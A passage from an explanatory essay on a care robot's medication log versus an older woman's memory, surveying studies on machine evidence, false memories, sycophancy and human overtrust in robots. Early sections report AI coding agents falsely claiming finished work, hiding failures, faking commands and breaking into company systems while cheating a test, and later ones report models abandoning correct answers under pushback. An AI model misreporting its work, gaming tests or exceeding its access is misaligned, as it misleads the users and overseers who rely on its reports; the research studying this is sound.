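The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. More capable models did not produce more honest reports of incomplete work. Agents told to share the job with helper agents covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, their reports were no more honest. The researchers chose long, demanding tasks and warn against applying their rates to all agents.

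Rates from ordinary use are lower but still high. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports, taken from real conversations between developers and coding agents, against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The rate is per report, and a report may contain many claims, most of them accurate.

They also sorted 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had conceded after a user objected. Models often give way when challenged, so a concession proves little by itself. The researchers therefore checked the records and set aside another 56 claims that the records could not settle. More than two-thirds of the 339 overstated what the agent had achieved. In 56 cases, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of a final one, like concluding that a pill was taken because the lid opened. One agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the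 real program, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Only 13 of the 339 were outright false accounts of which actions an agent had performed, or when.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the problems that developers raised. That is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. Problems became less frequent over time, but the share involving false reports grew. Of the failures that users described, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classed 10.3% as cases where an agent misreported its own actions. One user learned that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

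Agents also hide failures when the task is impossible. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that could not open or download a file mostly did not report the failure and gave a plausible answer instead. This is close to the case that should worry Anna's family, in which the robot reports on the pill even though its camera was blocked at 4 pm.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, because graders often cannot see whether the agent did the work. They did not test this, but OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to a similar cause. OpenAI then rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in this experiment.

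These rates don't apply to a pill dispenser whose entries come from a fixed rule, since nobody has trained such a rule to look successful. They matter more for a robot that uses a language model both to carry out tasks and to report on them. If such a robot tells the daughter that it gave her mother the pill, she should ask for the record behind the claim, because these studies found such statements unreliable.

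Comparing a report with the record can usually expose a false one. Yang and colleagues built an AI detector that checks each claim against the transcript. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Without their list of typical errors, the same AI model caught only 60%. But this check works only if the agent cannot alter the transcript. Smyth and colleagues recount an incident in which agents tried to cheat on a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked commands.

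### When a household device becomes a witness

People may also use an accurate record for a purpose its designers never intended. Salvini and colleagues call this danger "function creep", in which information from a device built for something else is used as evidence. A smartwatch measures its owner's heartbeat for the owner's benefit, but a court may use the same data to decide whether the owner was asleep. Anna's robot is meant to remind her about pills, but her family or an insurer may use its log to decide whether she is telling the truth.

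The designers' original purpose can bias the record. Salvini and colleagues quote an example from *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* about cars that detect drowsy drivers. To limit its own liability, a manufacturer may set the alarm to go off at the first sign of possible drowsiness. An unnecessary warning does little harm on the road, but after a crash it is evidence against a driver who may have been only slightly tired or not tired at all.

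The maker of Anna's robot could have a similar motive to record "missed dose" whenever the sensors leave any doubt, so that no family could complain that the warning came too late. The log would then often contradict patients who had taken their pills. An investigator couldn't tell this from the entry and would have to find out what threshold the maker set and how often the robot gives false alarms.

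Salvini and colleagues therefore advise investigators to treat a robot's spoken account as one source among several. They ask whether the account would be neutral and how anyone could be sure that the robot's reasoning software was working. Their model is air accident investigation, in which investigators use flight recorder data to work out why an aircraft crashed but do not treat the data as the explanation. They also say investigators should always be able to extract the robot's raw data.

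They also worry that a judge who knows little about AI but knows that human witnesses lie and misremember may accept whatever a robot reports. Challenging the robot's account requires an expert on that system, who may be expensive, and the people who understand it best may work for a manufacturer that is a party to the case.

Human accounts of robots need some care too. Accident investigators told the researchers that people describe social robots as shy or as behaving oddly, but nobody expects a flight crew to call the flight control system "a bit aggressive". If Anna says that the robot "didn't want" her to take the pill, her daughter should ask what it did.

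### Roth's taxonomy and the dangers of machine evidence

The American legal scholar Andrea Roth has worked out when a machine's output needs this kind of scrutiny. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth argues that the complexity of the machine does not decide the matter. What matters is whether somebody is relying on the truth of a claim that the machine itself has made. Three uses of machines do not depend on the machine's credibility:

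- A machine may only pass on what a person said, as email and tape recorders do.
- It may be a tool that helps a human observer, like a microscope.
- Its output may serve to prove something other than its content, such as a printout that shows the printer had ink.

Roth divides evidence that depends on a machine's credibility into five groups: images, readings from basic scientific instruments, computerised business records, devices and software made for use in legal cases, and other complex systems, including robots.

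Anna's robot could supply several of these kinds of evidence. A recording of her saying "I've had it" would be her own statement, which the robot only passes on. A camera image of her hand on the pillbox would count as image evidence. The entry "taken, 4 pm" is a claim by the machine and needs to be checked as one. But if the daughter uses that entry only to show that the robot was switched on that afternoon, it doesn't matter whether "taken" is true.

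Lawyers traditionally worry that a human source may be insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken in what it perceived. Roth describes matching "black box dangers" for machines, the first of which is falsehood by design. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions during tests. Machines can also learn to deceive. In one experiment, robots came to suppress signals that would have led other robots to food.

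A machine may also be "inarticulate", meaning that people draw the wrong conclusion from its otherwise sound output. A worn battery can make an eight on a display look like a six. A thermometer beside an air vent may correctly measure the air around it but mislead people about the temperature of the room. A robot's record that a pill was "taken" could be inarticulate if the maker uses the word to mean only that the robot handed over the pill.

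Last, analytical error may come from a mistake in the code, a bad assumption or a wrong input. Faulty software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Police computers have wrongly listed suspects as wanted because nobody had deleted an old warrant. Anna's robot would report a missed dose every afternoon if her doctor had cancelled the pill and nobody had updated the schedule.

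A New York murder case that Roth describes shows how much can depend on the assumptions. Police had a mixture of DNA from under the fingernail of a boy who had been strangled, and suspected Nick Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. They sent the data to the maker of the program TrueAllele, which found no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then had the data analysed with another program, STRmix, which found them 300,000 times more probable if Hillary was a source of the DNA than if a random person was. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that produced the data had not done the required validation studies, and Hillary was acquitted. Both programs used the same laboratory data, so checking those data could not have shown which program was right.

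Some defendants have argued that a machine's output is a statement by its programmer, who should therefore have to appear in court. Roth disagrees, because the programmer did not witness the events the machine reports. The robot's programmer could tell Anna's daughter which signals produce the word "taken", but not whether Anna swallowed the pill.

A failed upload or a dead battery can leave a gap in a home robot's record much like memory loss, and unlike a person, the robot may give no sign that anything is missing. This weakens Roth's comparison with human witnesses, in which she suggests that machines may be incapable of memory loss. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth warns that such tools can appear more reliable than they are, because they seem objective and their workings are hidden.

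## How the two accounts influence each other

Suppose that at five o'clock Anna wonders aloud whether she has had her pill, and the robot tells her that she took it at four. When her daughter phones that evening, Anna says that she took it. Her account matches the robot's log, but she may only be repeating what the robot told her. Anna can also influence the robot. She may insist that she never took the pill, and the robot may apologise and change its log to match. In both cases the two accounts give the daughter little more evidence than one would, because they count as separate evidence only if neither shaped the other.

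### How a later report gets into a memory

People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, using incomplete traces and filling the gaps with what they expect or have since learned. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* describes a prominent explanation of the errors that result, the source monitoring framework. On this view, people store a memory together with information about when, where and how they acquired it, and at recall they have to work out where each detail came from. If Anna remembers the idea that she swallowed her pill, but not that the idea came from the robot, she may mistake it for a memory of swallowing the pill.

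The misinformation effect occurs when false details that a person encounters after an event enter their memory of it. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues trace the research back to the early 1970s in *The history of an idea* (2025). In one early experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some viewers how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and used the word "hit" for others. The "smashed" group gave higher speeds. A week later, that group was also more likely to remember broken glass, although there had been none.

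Anna's circumstances make her more vulnerable than most to misinformation. According to Loftus and colleagues, people accept false details more readily as time passes, probably because a faded memory makes the discrepancy harder to notice. Repetition strengthens the effect, especially when the same falsehood comes in different forms, as it would if the robot announced a wrong dose and also showed it on a screen. Older adults are more susceptible than young ones. But a good memory offers little protection, since people who can recall their own past in extraordinary detail accepted as much misinformation as everyone else.

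Accurate information can also improve a memory. If the log is right, the robot's reminder may help Anna recover a real memory of taking the pill with her tea. Her daughter could not easily tell from Anna's account whether the memory was real, because false memories can be detailed too.

Some people may also repeat a false detail without remembering it, because they think the questioner expects it. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a new version of a 1978 experiment. Participants watched a car accident made in Grand Theft Auto, and in a second session they read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Those who read about the wrong traffic sign were less likely to report the right one. When the researchers offered four possible answers and let participants bet points according to their confidence, the effect shrank but did not disappear.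 So part of the effect came from a wish to give the expected answer, and part probably came from memory. The difference hardly matters for the daughter, since Anna's "yes, I took it" is no longer independent in either case.

False evidence can change what people believe about their own actions. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a simple card game and then saw doctored video that appeared to show them cheating. Many came to believe that they had cheated, and some signed false statements or supplied invented details. So if a clerk whose till comes up short accepts the accounting system's figure after hours in front of it, that doesn't necessarily confirm that the figure is correct.

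### Robots and chatbots as the source of the false detail

The first experiment with a robot suggested that machines might not distort witnesses' memories. Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013), in *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, showed 101 participants a slideshow of a theft, after which either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO interviewed them. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013) reports that a hidden operator controlled the robot, and that the human interviewers used the same script and were told to be as robotic as possible. Some interviews mentioned objects that had not been in the slides. Participants who heard these false details from a person had 40% less accurate recall than those who heard none, but the researchers found no significant effect when the robot mentioned them.

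That finding is less certain than it sounds, because each interviewer's result comes from comparing only about 48 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect from the robot.

Ten years later, *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023) found the opposite. In two experiments with 120 participants in total, a social robot occasionally gave people wrong information about words before a recognition test. 77% of the words it got wrong became false memories, and the robot was as influential as a human.

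The largest of these studies used a chatbot. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. After a few minutes of Pac-Man, one group had no interview. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and a fourth from a chatbot that also used a language model to comment on each answer. All four groups then answered questions about the video, and did so again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that participants reported as true.

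| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People interviewed by the generative chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as people who were not interviewed. A week later the ratio was below two, because the people who were not interviewed had started to make mistakes too. Those interviewed by the chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who were not interviewed.

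The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so asking the questions through a chatbot had no clear effect in itself. The generative chatbot's feedback probably made it more misleading. The researchers had instructed it to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. One question assumed that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked. If a participant accepted this, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle.

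One exchange closely resembles Anna's situation. The chatbot asked a participant about a robber with a tattoo, although none of the robbers had one. When the participant was not sure there had been a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that few people had noticed it. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo. This is a single case, and the study did not measure how often an appeal to records has that effect. A care robot that answers Anna's doubts by citing its log would be making the same appeal, but its records would exist.

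A robot's appearance seems to have little effect on how far its account misleads people. In the New Zealand thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. The robot's looks made no difference to how far people were misled in either of two experiments, even when the researcher drew attention to how much they trusted it. But the robot was only the supposed author of a text, so a robot that speaks and moves might give a different result.

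### Why the results disagree

The wording of the misinformation explains only part of the disagreement. Bethel's robot included false objects in its questions and moved on, whereas Chan's generative chatbot confirmed the false answers and added detail to them. But Chan's scripted chatbot also just asked questions, and it still more than doubled the number of false memories on the first day.

The tasks also differed. Participants in the 2013 study had to remember objects from a crime scene, and those in the 2023 study had to recognise words. It is probably easier to misremember whether a particular word came up than whether there was a gun on the table.

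People may also have thought differently about the source. Everybody in the 2013 study had played a trivia game with NAO before the interview and may not have thought of it as an authority on a theft, whereas Chan and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. Bilge Mutlu, who studies human-computer interaction, suggested that people in the 2013 study did not pick up cues from the robot because people have good mental models of other humans but not of robots. A later experiment with children fits the idea that social pressure plays a role. Misleading information from a human interviewer impaired the children's memory but the same kind of information from a robot did not, even though the interviews followed a protocol designed to protect child witnesses.

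If unfamiliarity protected people in 2013, that protection has probably weakened, since many people now talk to machines every day. The evidence is mixed. In Chan and colleagues' study, people who knew more about AI technology formed more false memories, but people with more chatbot experience formed fewer. The simplest way to find out whether the result has changed since 2013 would be to repeat that experiment with the same robot and script.

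The later studies look like the better guide for a household with a talking robot, because Anna's robot would reply to her, as the generative chatbot did. The robot was also in the room at 4 pm, which gives it an authority that no interviewer in these experiments had.

In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read a misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false information. The summary increased false memories, and the chatbot increased them significantly more. The MIT Media Lab reports that AI-edited images, and particularly AI-generated videos made from them, also increased false recollections, by up to two times compared with unedited images. This would matter if a robot illustrated its account with a reconstruction instead of its camera footage.

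An AI can also shape a witness's account without planting false details. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and wrote a statement with GPT's help. Half used an ordinary version, and half used one that followed a standard eyewitness protocol. Among users of the ordinary version, those who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. That group also judged the intruder more harshly. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered matched their actual recall better. Every participant used GPT, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better alone.

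### Whether warnings and early statements protect a witness

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the robot sometimes warned people that its information might be wrong. A single warning did not reduce false memories. Warnings about particular items made people more cautious in general, but the items still became false memories. A robot that says "probably taken" may therefore leave Anna with much the same memory as one that says "taken".

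Other research on warnings is more encouraging. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026) summarises many studies in which warnings reduced the misinformation effect, including warnings given afterwards. Loftus and colleagues describe an analysis in which warnings after the event cut the effect by nearly half on average, although they did nothing in some studies. The source of the warning may explain some of the difference. In the 2026 study, participants were warned that other people's reports might be wrong and told to rely on their own memory. Huang's robot cast doubt on its own statements but kept making them. It might help more if the daughter said, "The robot could be wrong, so tell me only what you remember yourself."

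Anna might also protect her memory by giving her account before she hears the robot's. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* reviews research on a questionnaire that witnesses fill in by themselves soon after an event. In one pair of experiments, people who had completed it were more resistant to a misleading news report and to misleading questions. Other researchers found no protection when the false details came up in a discussion, which is closer to a chat with a robot. Some experiments have found that an early memory test makes people more open to misinformation. But an early statement is useful even if it doesn't protect Anna's memory. If she told her daughter at half past four that she had left the pill on the table, her daughter knows what she thought before the robot contradicted her.

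### When the robot gives way to the person

A fixed rule that writes "taken" when the lid opens will not change its entry because Anna complains. A language model that speaks for the robot might. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and they usually measure it by asking a model a question, objecting to its answer and recording whether the answer changes. (This differs from a person's decision to follow a robot against her own memory, which need not change the memory at all.)

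*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that chat models drop a correct answer in 10% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the wording. It also followed 13 versions of open models from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, to the released assistant. When challenged with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the early versions mostly kept their answers, but every version that had been trained further to be an assistant changed its answers more often.

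An objection is more likely to change a model's answer when it names another answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that naming one raised the share of models' answers that matched the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named another answer, most assistants gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones. Anna's complaint will always name another answer, because saying that she did not take a pill implies that it is still to be taken. The robot's initial certainty may therefore do little to stop it from abandoning a correct account.

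Models also give in about things they can see. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested current models on questions about images. Four of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave in 57% to 78% of the time. They did so as readily about what was plainly visible as about what they had to work out. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in under 5% of the time on the first question in each series. Whether Anna can persuade her robot to abandon an account based on its own camera could therefore depend on which model the manufacturer chose.

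### Whether a changed answer is a better one

A robot that changes its account may be correcting a mistake. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, in which models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. The daughter needs to know how often the robot abandons right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both on multiple-choice questions with four small open models. Suppose that a model is right at first in a share *a* of cases, abandons a share *k* of its right answers when a user objects, and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The change in its accuracy is then

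(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

so an objection helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). One model, Qwen3-4B, was right 66% of the time. With room for a long reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Its break-even point was therefore 76%, and objections raised its accuracy by 5.7 points.

The same rates would do harm if the robot were usually right. If 95 of every 100 entries Anna disputed were correct, the robot would wrongly withdraw about 13 of them and correct only about two of the other five, which means most of its apologies would be mistakes. Anna is more likely to dispute wrong entries than right ones, so the entries she challenges are probably less accurate than the log as a whole, and the robot would do better than this. But the family cannot tell how much better without knowing how often her complaints are justified.

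When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's replies to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and objections no longer improved its accuracy. A care robot's spoken reply is usually shorter than that. Lee's rates come from small models and general knowledge questions, so they are a poor guide to any particular robot, but the break-even rule applies to every robot.

Larger models differ in what they do after an objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven leading models, six of them on arithmetic problems. After most of the polite objections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation again in 70% to 91% of replies, and the great majority of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more often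 than wrong ones. In one transcript, it announced a recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong figure.

Anna's robot cannot recalculate whether she swallowed a pill, so to check again it would have to reread the sensor records. If it says "I have checked, and you're right" without mentioning new evidence, the daughter has no reason to treat its agreement as support for her mother's account.

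A robot can be less likely to change its answer if it included evidence the first time. When Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a full written calculation supporting a correct answer, objections changed its answer much less often than when it had only the result. A flawed calculation also made the model less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer, at least when users merely disputed it. So a robot that stands by its account and gives reasons may still be wrong, for example because it has misinterpreted the opening of a lid.

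Whether a model can see its earlier answer also affects how readily it gives way. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told them that another model disagreed. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. With the answer hidden, it also lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the other model's stated accuracy justified. So whether Anna's robot gives way could depend on whether its software shows the language model the original log entry, even though that has nothing to do with the pill.

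How someone presents the dispute also matters. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models accepted a counterargument more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when both answers appeared side by side. Detailed reasoning also swayed the models when it led to a wrong conclusion. The daughter would do better to start a new conversation, describe both accounts without taking sides, and ask which one the sensor records support, instead of telling the robot that her mother disagrees.

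She should also be careful with her mother's account of what the robot said. On one test, OLMo-2 7B, one of Lee's models, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. In an experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people sometimes mistook a model's corrections of a user for neutral replies or even agreement. Anna could therefore honestly report that the robot had backed down when its entry had never changed.

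If the robot backs down, it may then affect Anna's memory. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least able to notice that the retraction is wrong. If Anna did take the pill and has forgotten, the robot's apology confirms her mistake, much as Chan's chatbot confirmed the false details that participants had accepted. By evening she may be certain that she did not take it. Her daughter can look for this by comparing when Anna first complained with when the robot changed its entry.

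## Whom people believe in experiments

### A reminder against a remembered time

Most people who watch a care robot contradict its user's memory side with the robot. Wang and colleagues showed each of 176 participants one of four videos in which a robot announces the 4 pm medication but the user remembers 5 pm. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose 4 pm, 53 chose 5 pm, one would have skipped the medicine and nine gave other answers. Of the 166 who chose either time, 68.1% followed the robot.

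The four videos paired high or low transparency with high or low sociability. The high-transparency robot answered the user's doubts with an explanation and its system records, while the low-transparency robot only stated the time. The high-sociability robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations and gestured as it spoke, while the low-sociability robot gave only the health information. After choosing a time, participants wrote down the most likely cause of the discrepancy. The table gives the four most common causes and, among the people who named each one, the share who had followed the robot.

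| Most likely cause | Low transparency | High transparency | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own error | 50.0% | 21.6% | 87.3% |
| A problem with the robot | 20.5% | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 4.5% | 35.2% | 34.3% |
| A clock change | 12.5% | 5.7% | 62.5% |

When the robot explained itself, viewers blamed the user less and the rest of the household more. The robot mentioned the family's shared account, which gave viewers someone else to suspect, and this probably mattered more than openness in general.

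The explanation had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. Of those who picked one of the two times, 73% followed the robot that explained nothing and 63% followed the one that explained itself. The gap is in the direction one would expect from the table. An experiment would need more than three times as many people to detect a gap of that size reliably, so explanations may well change behaviour somewhat. Sociability also made no significant difference, although the sociable robot persuaded slightly more people.

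Wang and colleagues see signs of overtrust in these results, meaning that people relied on the robot more than its reliability warranted. Their most striking evidence is that 45.7% of the people who blamed the robot would still have done what it said. But they counted "settings were updated" as a robot-related cause along with malfunctions, and an updated setting may be correct. Participants also chose a time before explaining the discrepancy, so some may have looked for a cause that fitted their choice.

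The experiment relied on videos and a fictional user's memory, and it used only one model of robot. The researchers compared the 68.1% with an even split, which shows that people preferred the robot's time to the remembered one. But the experiment had no human adviser, and a husband who said "It's four o'clock, time for your pill" might have persuaded just as many people.

### When people doubt what they saw

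Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who had seen the evidence themselves. Participants played a 12-round simulation of drone warfare. In each round, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, every one with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer, then decided whether to fire a missile.

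The robot disagreed with people in a random half of the rounds, regardless of the right answer. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in the second, which ran online, did so 67.3% of the time. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. Deferring to the robot made people less accurate. In the first experiment, they were right 72.1% of the time before they heard from the robot and 53.8% of the time after it disagreed. In the second, their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

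This is a cleaner measure of overtrust than the medication study, because the researchers knew that the advice was worthless. The participants did not know this. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and although the robot had said that it could make mistakes, it had also introduced itself as a partner programmed to process images. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who believes that a robot is right more often than she is should usually switch when it disagrees with her, so if she made a mistake, it was in believing that the robot was better at the task.

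One clue was how often the robot disagreed with the person. If a person is right 72% of the time, the robot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90, or about 32%, of rounds. This robot disagreed in 50%. But over 12 rounds, that is the difference between about four disagreements and six, which few people would notice while trying to remember the symbols.

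People's confidence in their answers made a large difference to whether they kept them when the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer had initially rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who gave way. The figures were almost the same in the second experiment. Even those who kept their answer became less confident, by eight or nine points on average. Participants became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although it agreed at random and so gave them no information. If Anna remembers taking her pill and the log confirms it, she will probably feel more certain too, whether or not the log is reliable.

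The researchers tried to make the decision feel grave by reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. People still deferred in most cases, but they were less likely to do so after identifying the target as civilian than after identifying it as hostile, probably because deferring then meant killing people they had first judged innocent. The severity of each possible mistake therefore seems to have influenced whom they followed. The researchers did not run a version with trivial stakes, so the experiments cannot show whether people defer more or less when the stakes are higher.

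The robot's form hardly mattered. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a plain machine that talked, and 65.1% with a machine that showed its verdicts in a text box. People who thought the robot intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests they were mainly deferring to its supposed competence. As in the medication study, nobody received advice from a person. The researchers consider it uncontroversial that uncertain people tend to change their minds when somebody disagrees with them.

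### Following a robot away from the exit

An evacuation is a good test of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output despite contrary evidence, because a person can see evidence against the robot while deciding whether to follow it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some participants, it went into the wrong room and drove in two circles before finding the right one. Participants then read a magazine article with the door closed while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm.

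When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. There were exit signs over the doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to refuse. With so few people, though, it would not be surprising for all of them to follow the robot even if a tenth of people in that position would refuse.

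The 26 were not unreasonable. Both exits could have led outside, and a guide robot might know where the fire was, so its directions did not contradict the exit signs. Additional trials gave people better reasons to doubt the robot. According to Computerworld, five people who had seen it break down still followed it in the emergency. When it pointed to a dark room with furniture piled up inside, two people followed its directions and two stayed beside it, and most people who faced that choice did not leave by the safe way they had come in. That is harder to defend than following the robot to a back exit, though very few people were in these trials.

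The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered for why people followed the robot. Participants may have realised they were in no real danger, followed it out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. If they were being polite or trying to finish, the experiment measured obedience and is weak evidence of whether they believed the robot.

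Later work has reproduced the main result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 people tested, alone and in groups, followed the robot. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an evacuation study in virtual reality, with a preregistered plan, and found that people's choice of exit and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical building. This is somewhat reassuring about experiments that rely on simulations, although the physical emergency was also staged.

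Not every robot has been so persuasive. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites an experiment by another group in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. It was the only test of a physical evacuation robot with human subjects that Wagner knew of at the time outside his own team's work. Wagner also worked on the 2016 and 2023 evacuation studies and on the drone experiments, so much of the evidence for extreme deference comes from one circle of researchers. He warns against assuming that people in a real emergency will behave as they do in a laboratory.

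### Plain facts and hard questions

Adults resist robots when they can check the answer by looking. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated an experiment from the 1950s by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is obvious, but the others at the table, who all work for the experimenter, sometimes give the same wrong answer first. Asch's participants went along with the group on about a third of those trials.

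Vollmer and colleagues tested 20 adults alone, 20 with three human accomplices and 20 with three small humanoid robots. The human accomplices made people less accurate, and 83% of the resulting wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no detectable effect. They then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children became less accurate when the robots were wrong, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

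The children may not have believed the robots. Asch's method measures whether people will say something false aloud to fit in, and people tend to resist the group when they write their answers privately. The researchers also point out that an adult experimenter had brought the robots into the classroom, so the children may have been deferring to her. The experiment did not test children with human accomplices, so it can't show whether robots pressure children more or less than other children do. With 20 adults per group, it could detect only fairly large effects on adults, and larger robots might have influenced them more than the small ones on the table did.

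The drone experiments and the line experiment both asked people to judge something they had seen, but the results were very different. In the line experiment the lines stayed on the screen, whereas the drone symbols had gone. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) reviews earlier studies that fit this pattern, in which people mostly ignored machines when the right answer was clear and followed them more when it was ambiguous. Anna at 4 pm, with the pill in her hand, is like the adults looking at the lines. By evening she is more like the drone participants, who had to rely on a brief memory they did not entirely trust.

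Riva and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a machine's answer or another person's when they can see both. They showed 156 people pictures of between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds, too briefly to count them. Participants then saw one estimate labeled "human being" and another labeled "AI", and gave their own. One estimate was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low, so neither source was better. Participants' answers were closer to the AI's. Of the 156, 121 said the AI had been more accurate, and one explained that an AI has "infinitely superior computing power". When people saw the pictures again without any advice, the AI's estimates still influenced their answers.

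In a second experiment, 102 people looked at dreamlike pictures from the card game Dixit and judged which of two ideas, one supposedly from a person and one from an AI, described each picture better. This time their answers were closer to the person's. The effects in both experiments were small. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly 58 or 59 people in 100 would have leaned towards the favoured source.

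Whether Anna swallowed a pill is a factual question, like the number of dots, so these results suggest that outsiders would lean slightly towards the log. If the dispute were about whether the robot had been rude to her, they would probably lean towards Anna. But the preference for humans on subjective questions may not last. The experiments date from before most people had used a chatbot, and Riva and colleagues expected their results to change as AI systems became better at interpreting images.

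### Whether people trust the machine over themselves or over someone else

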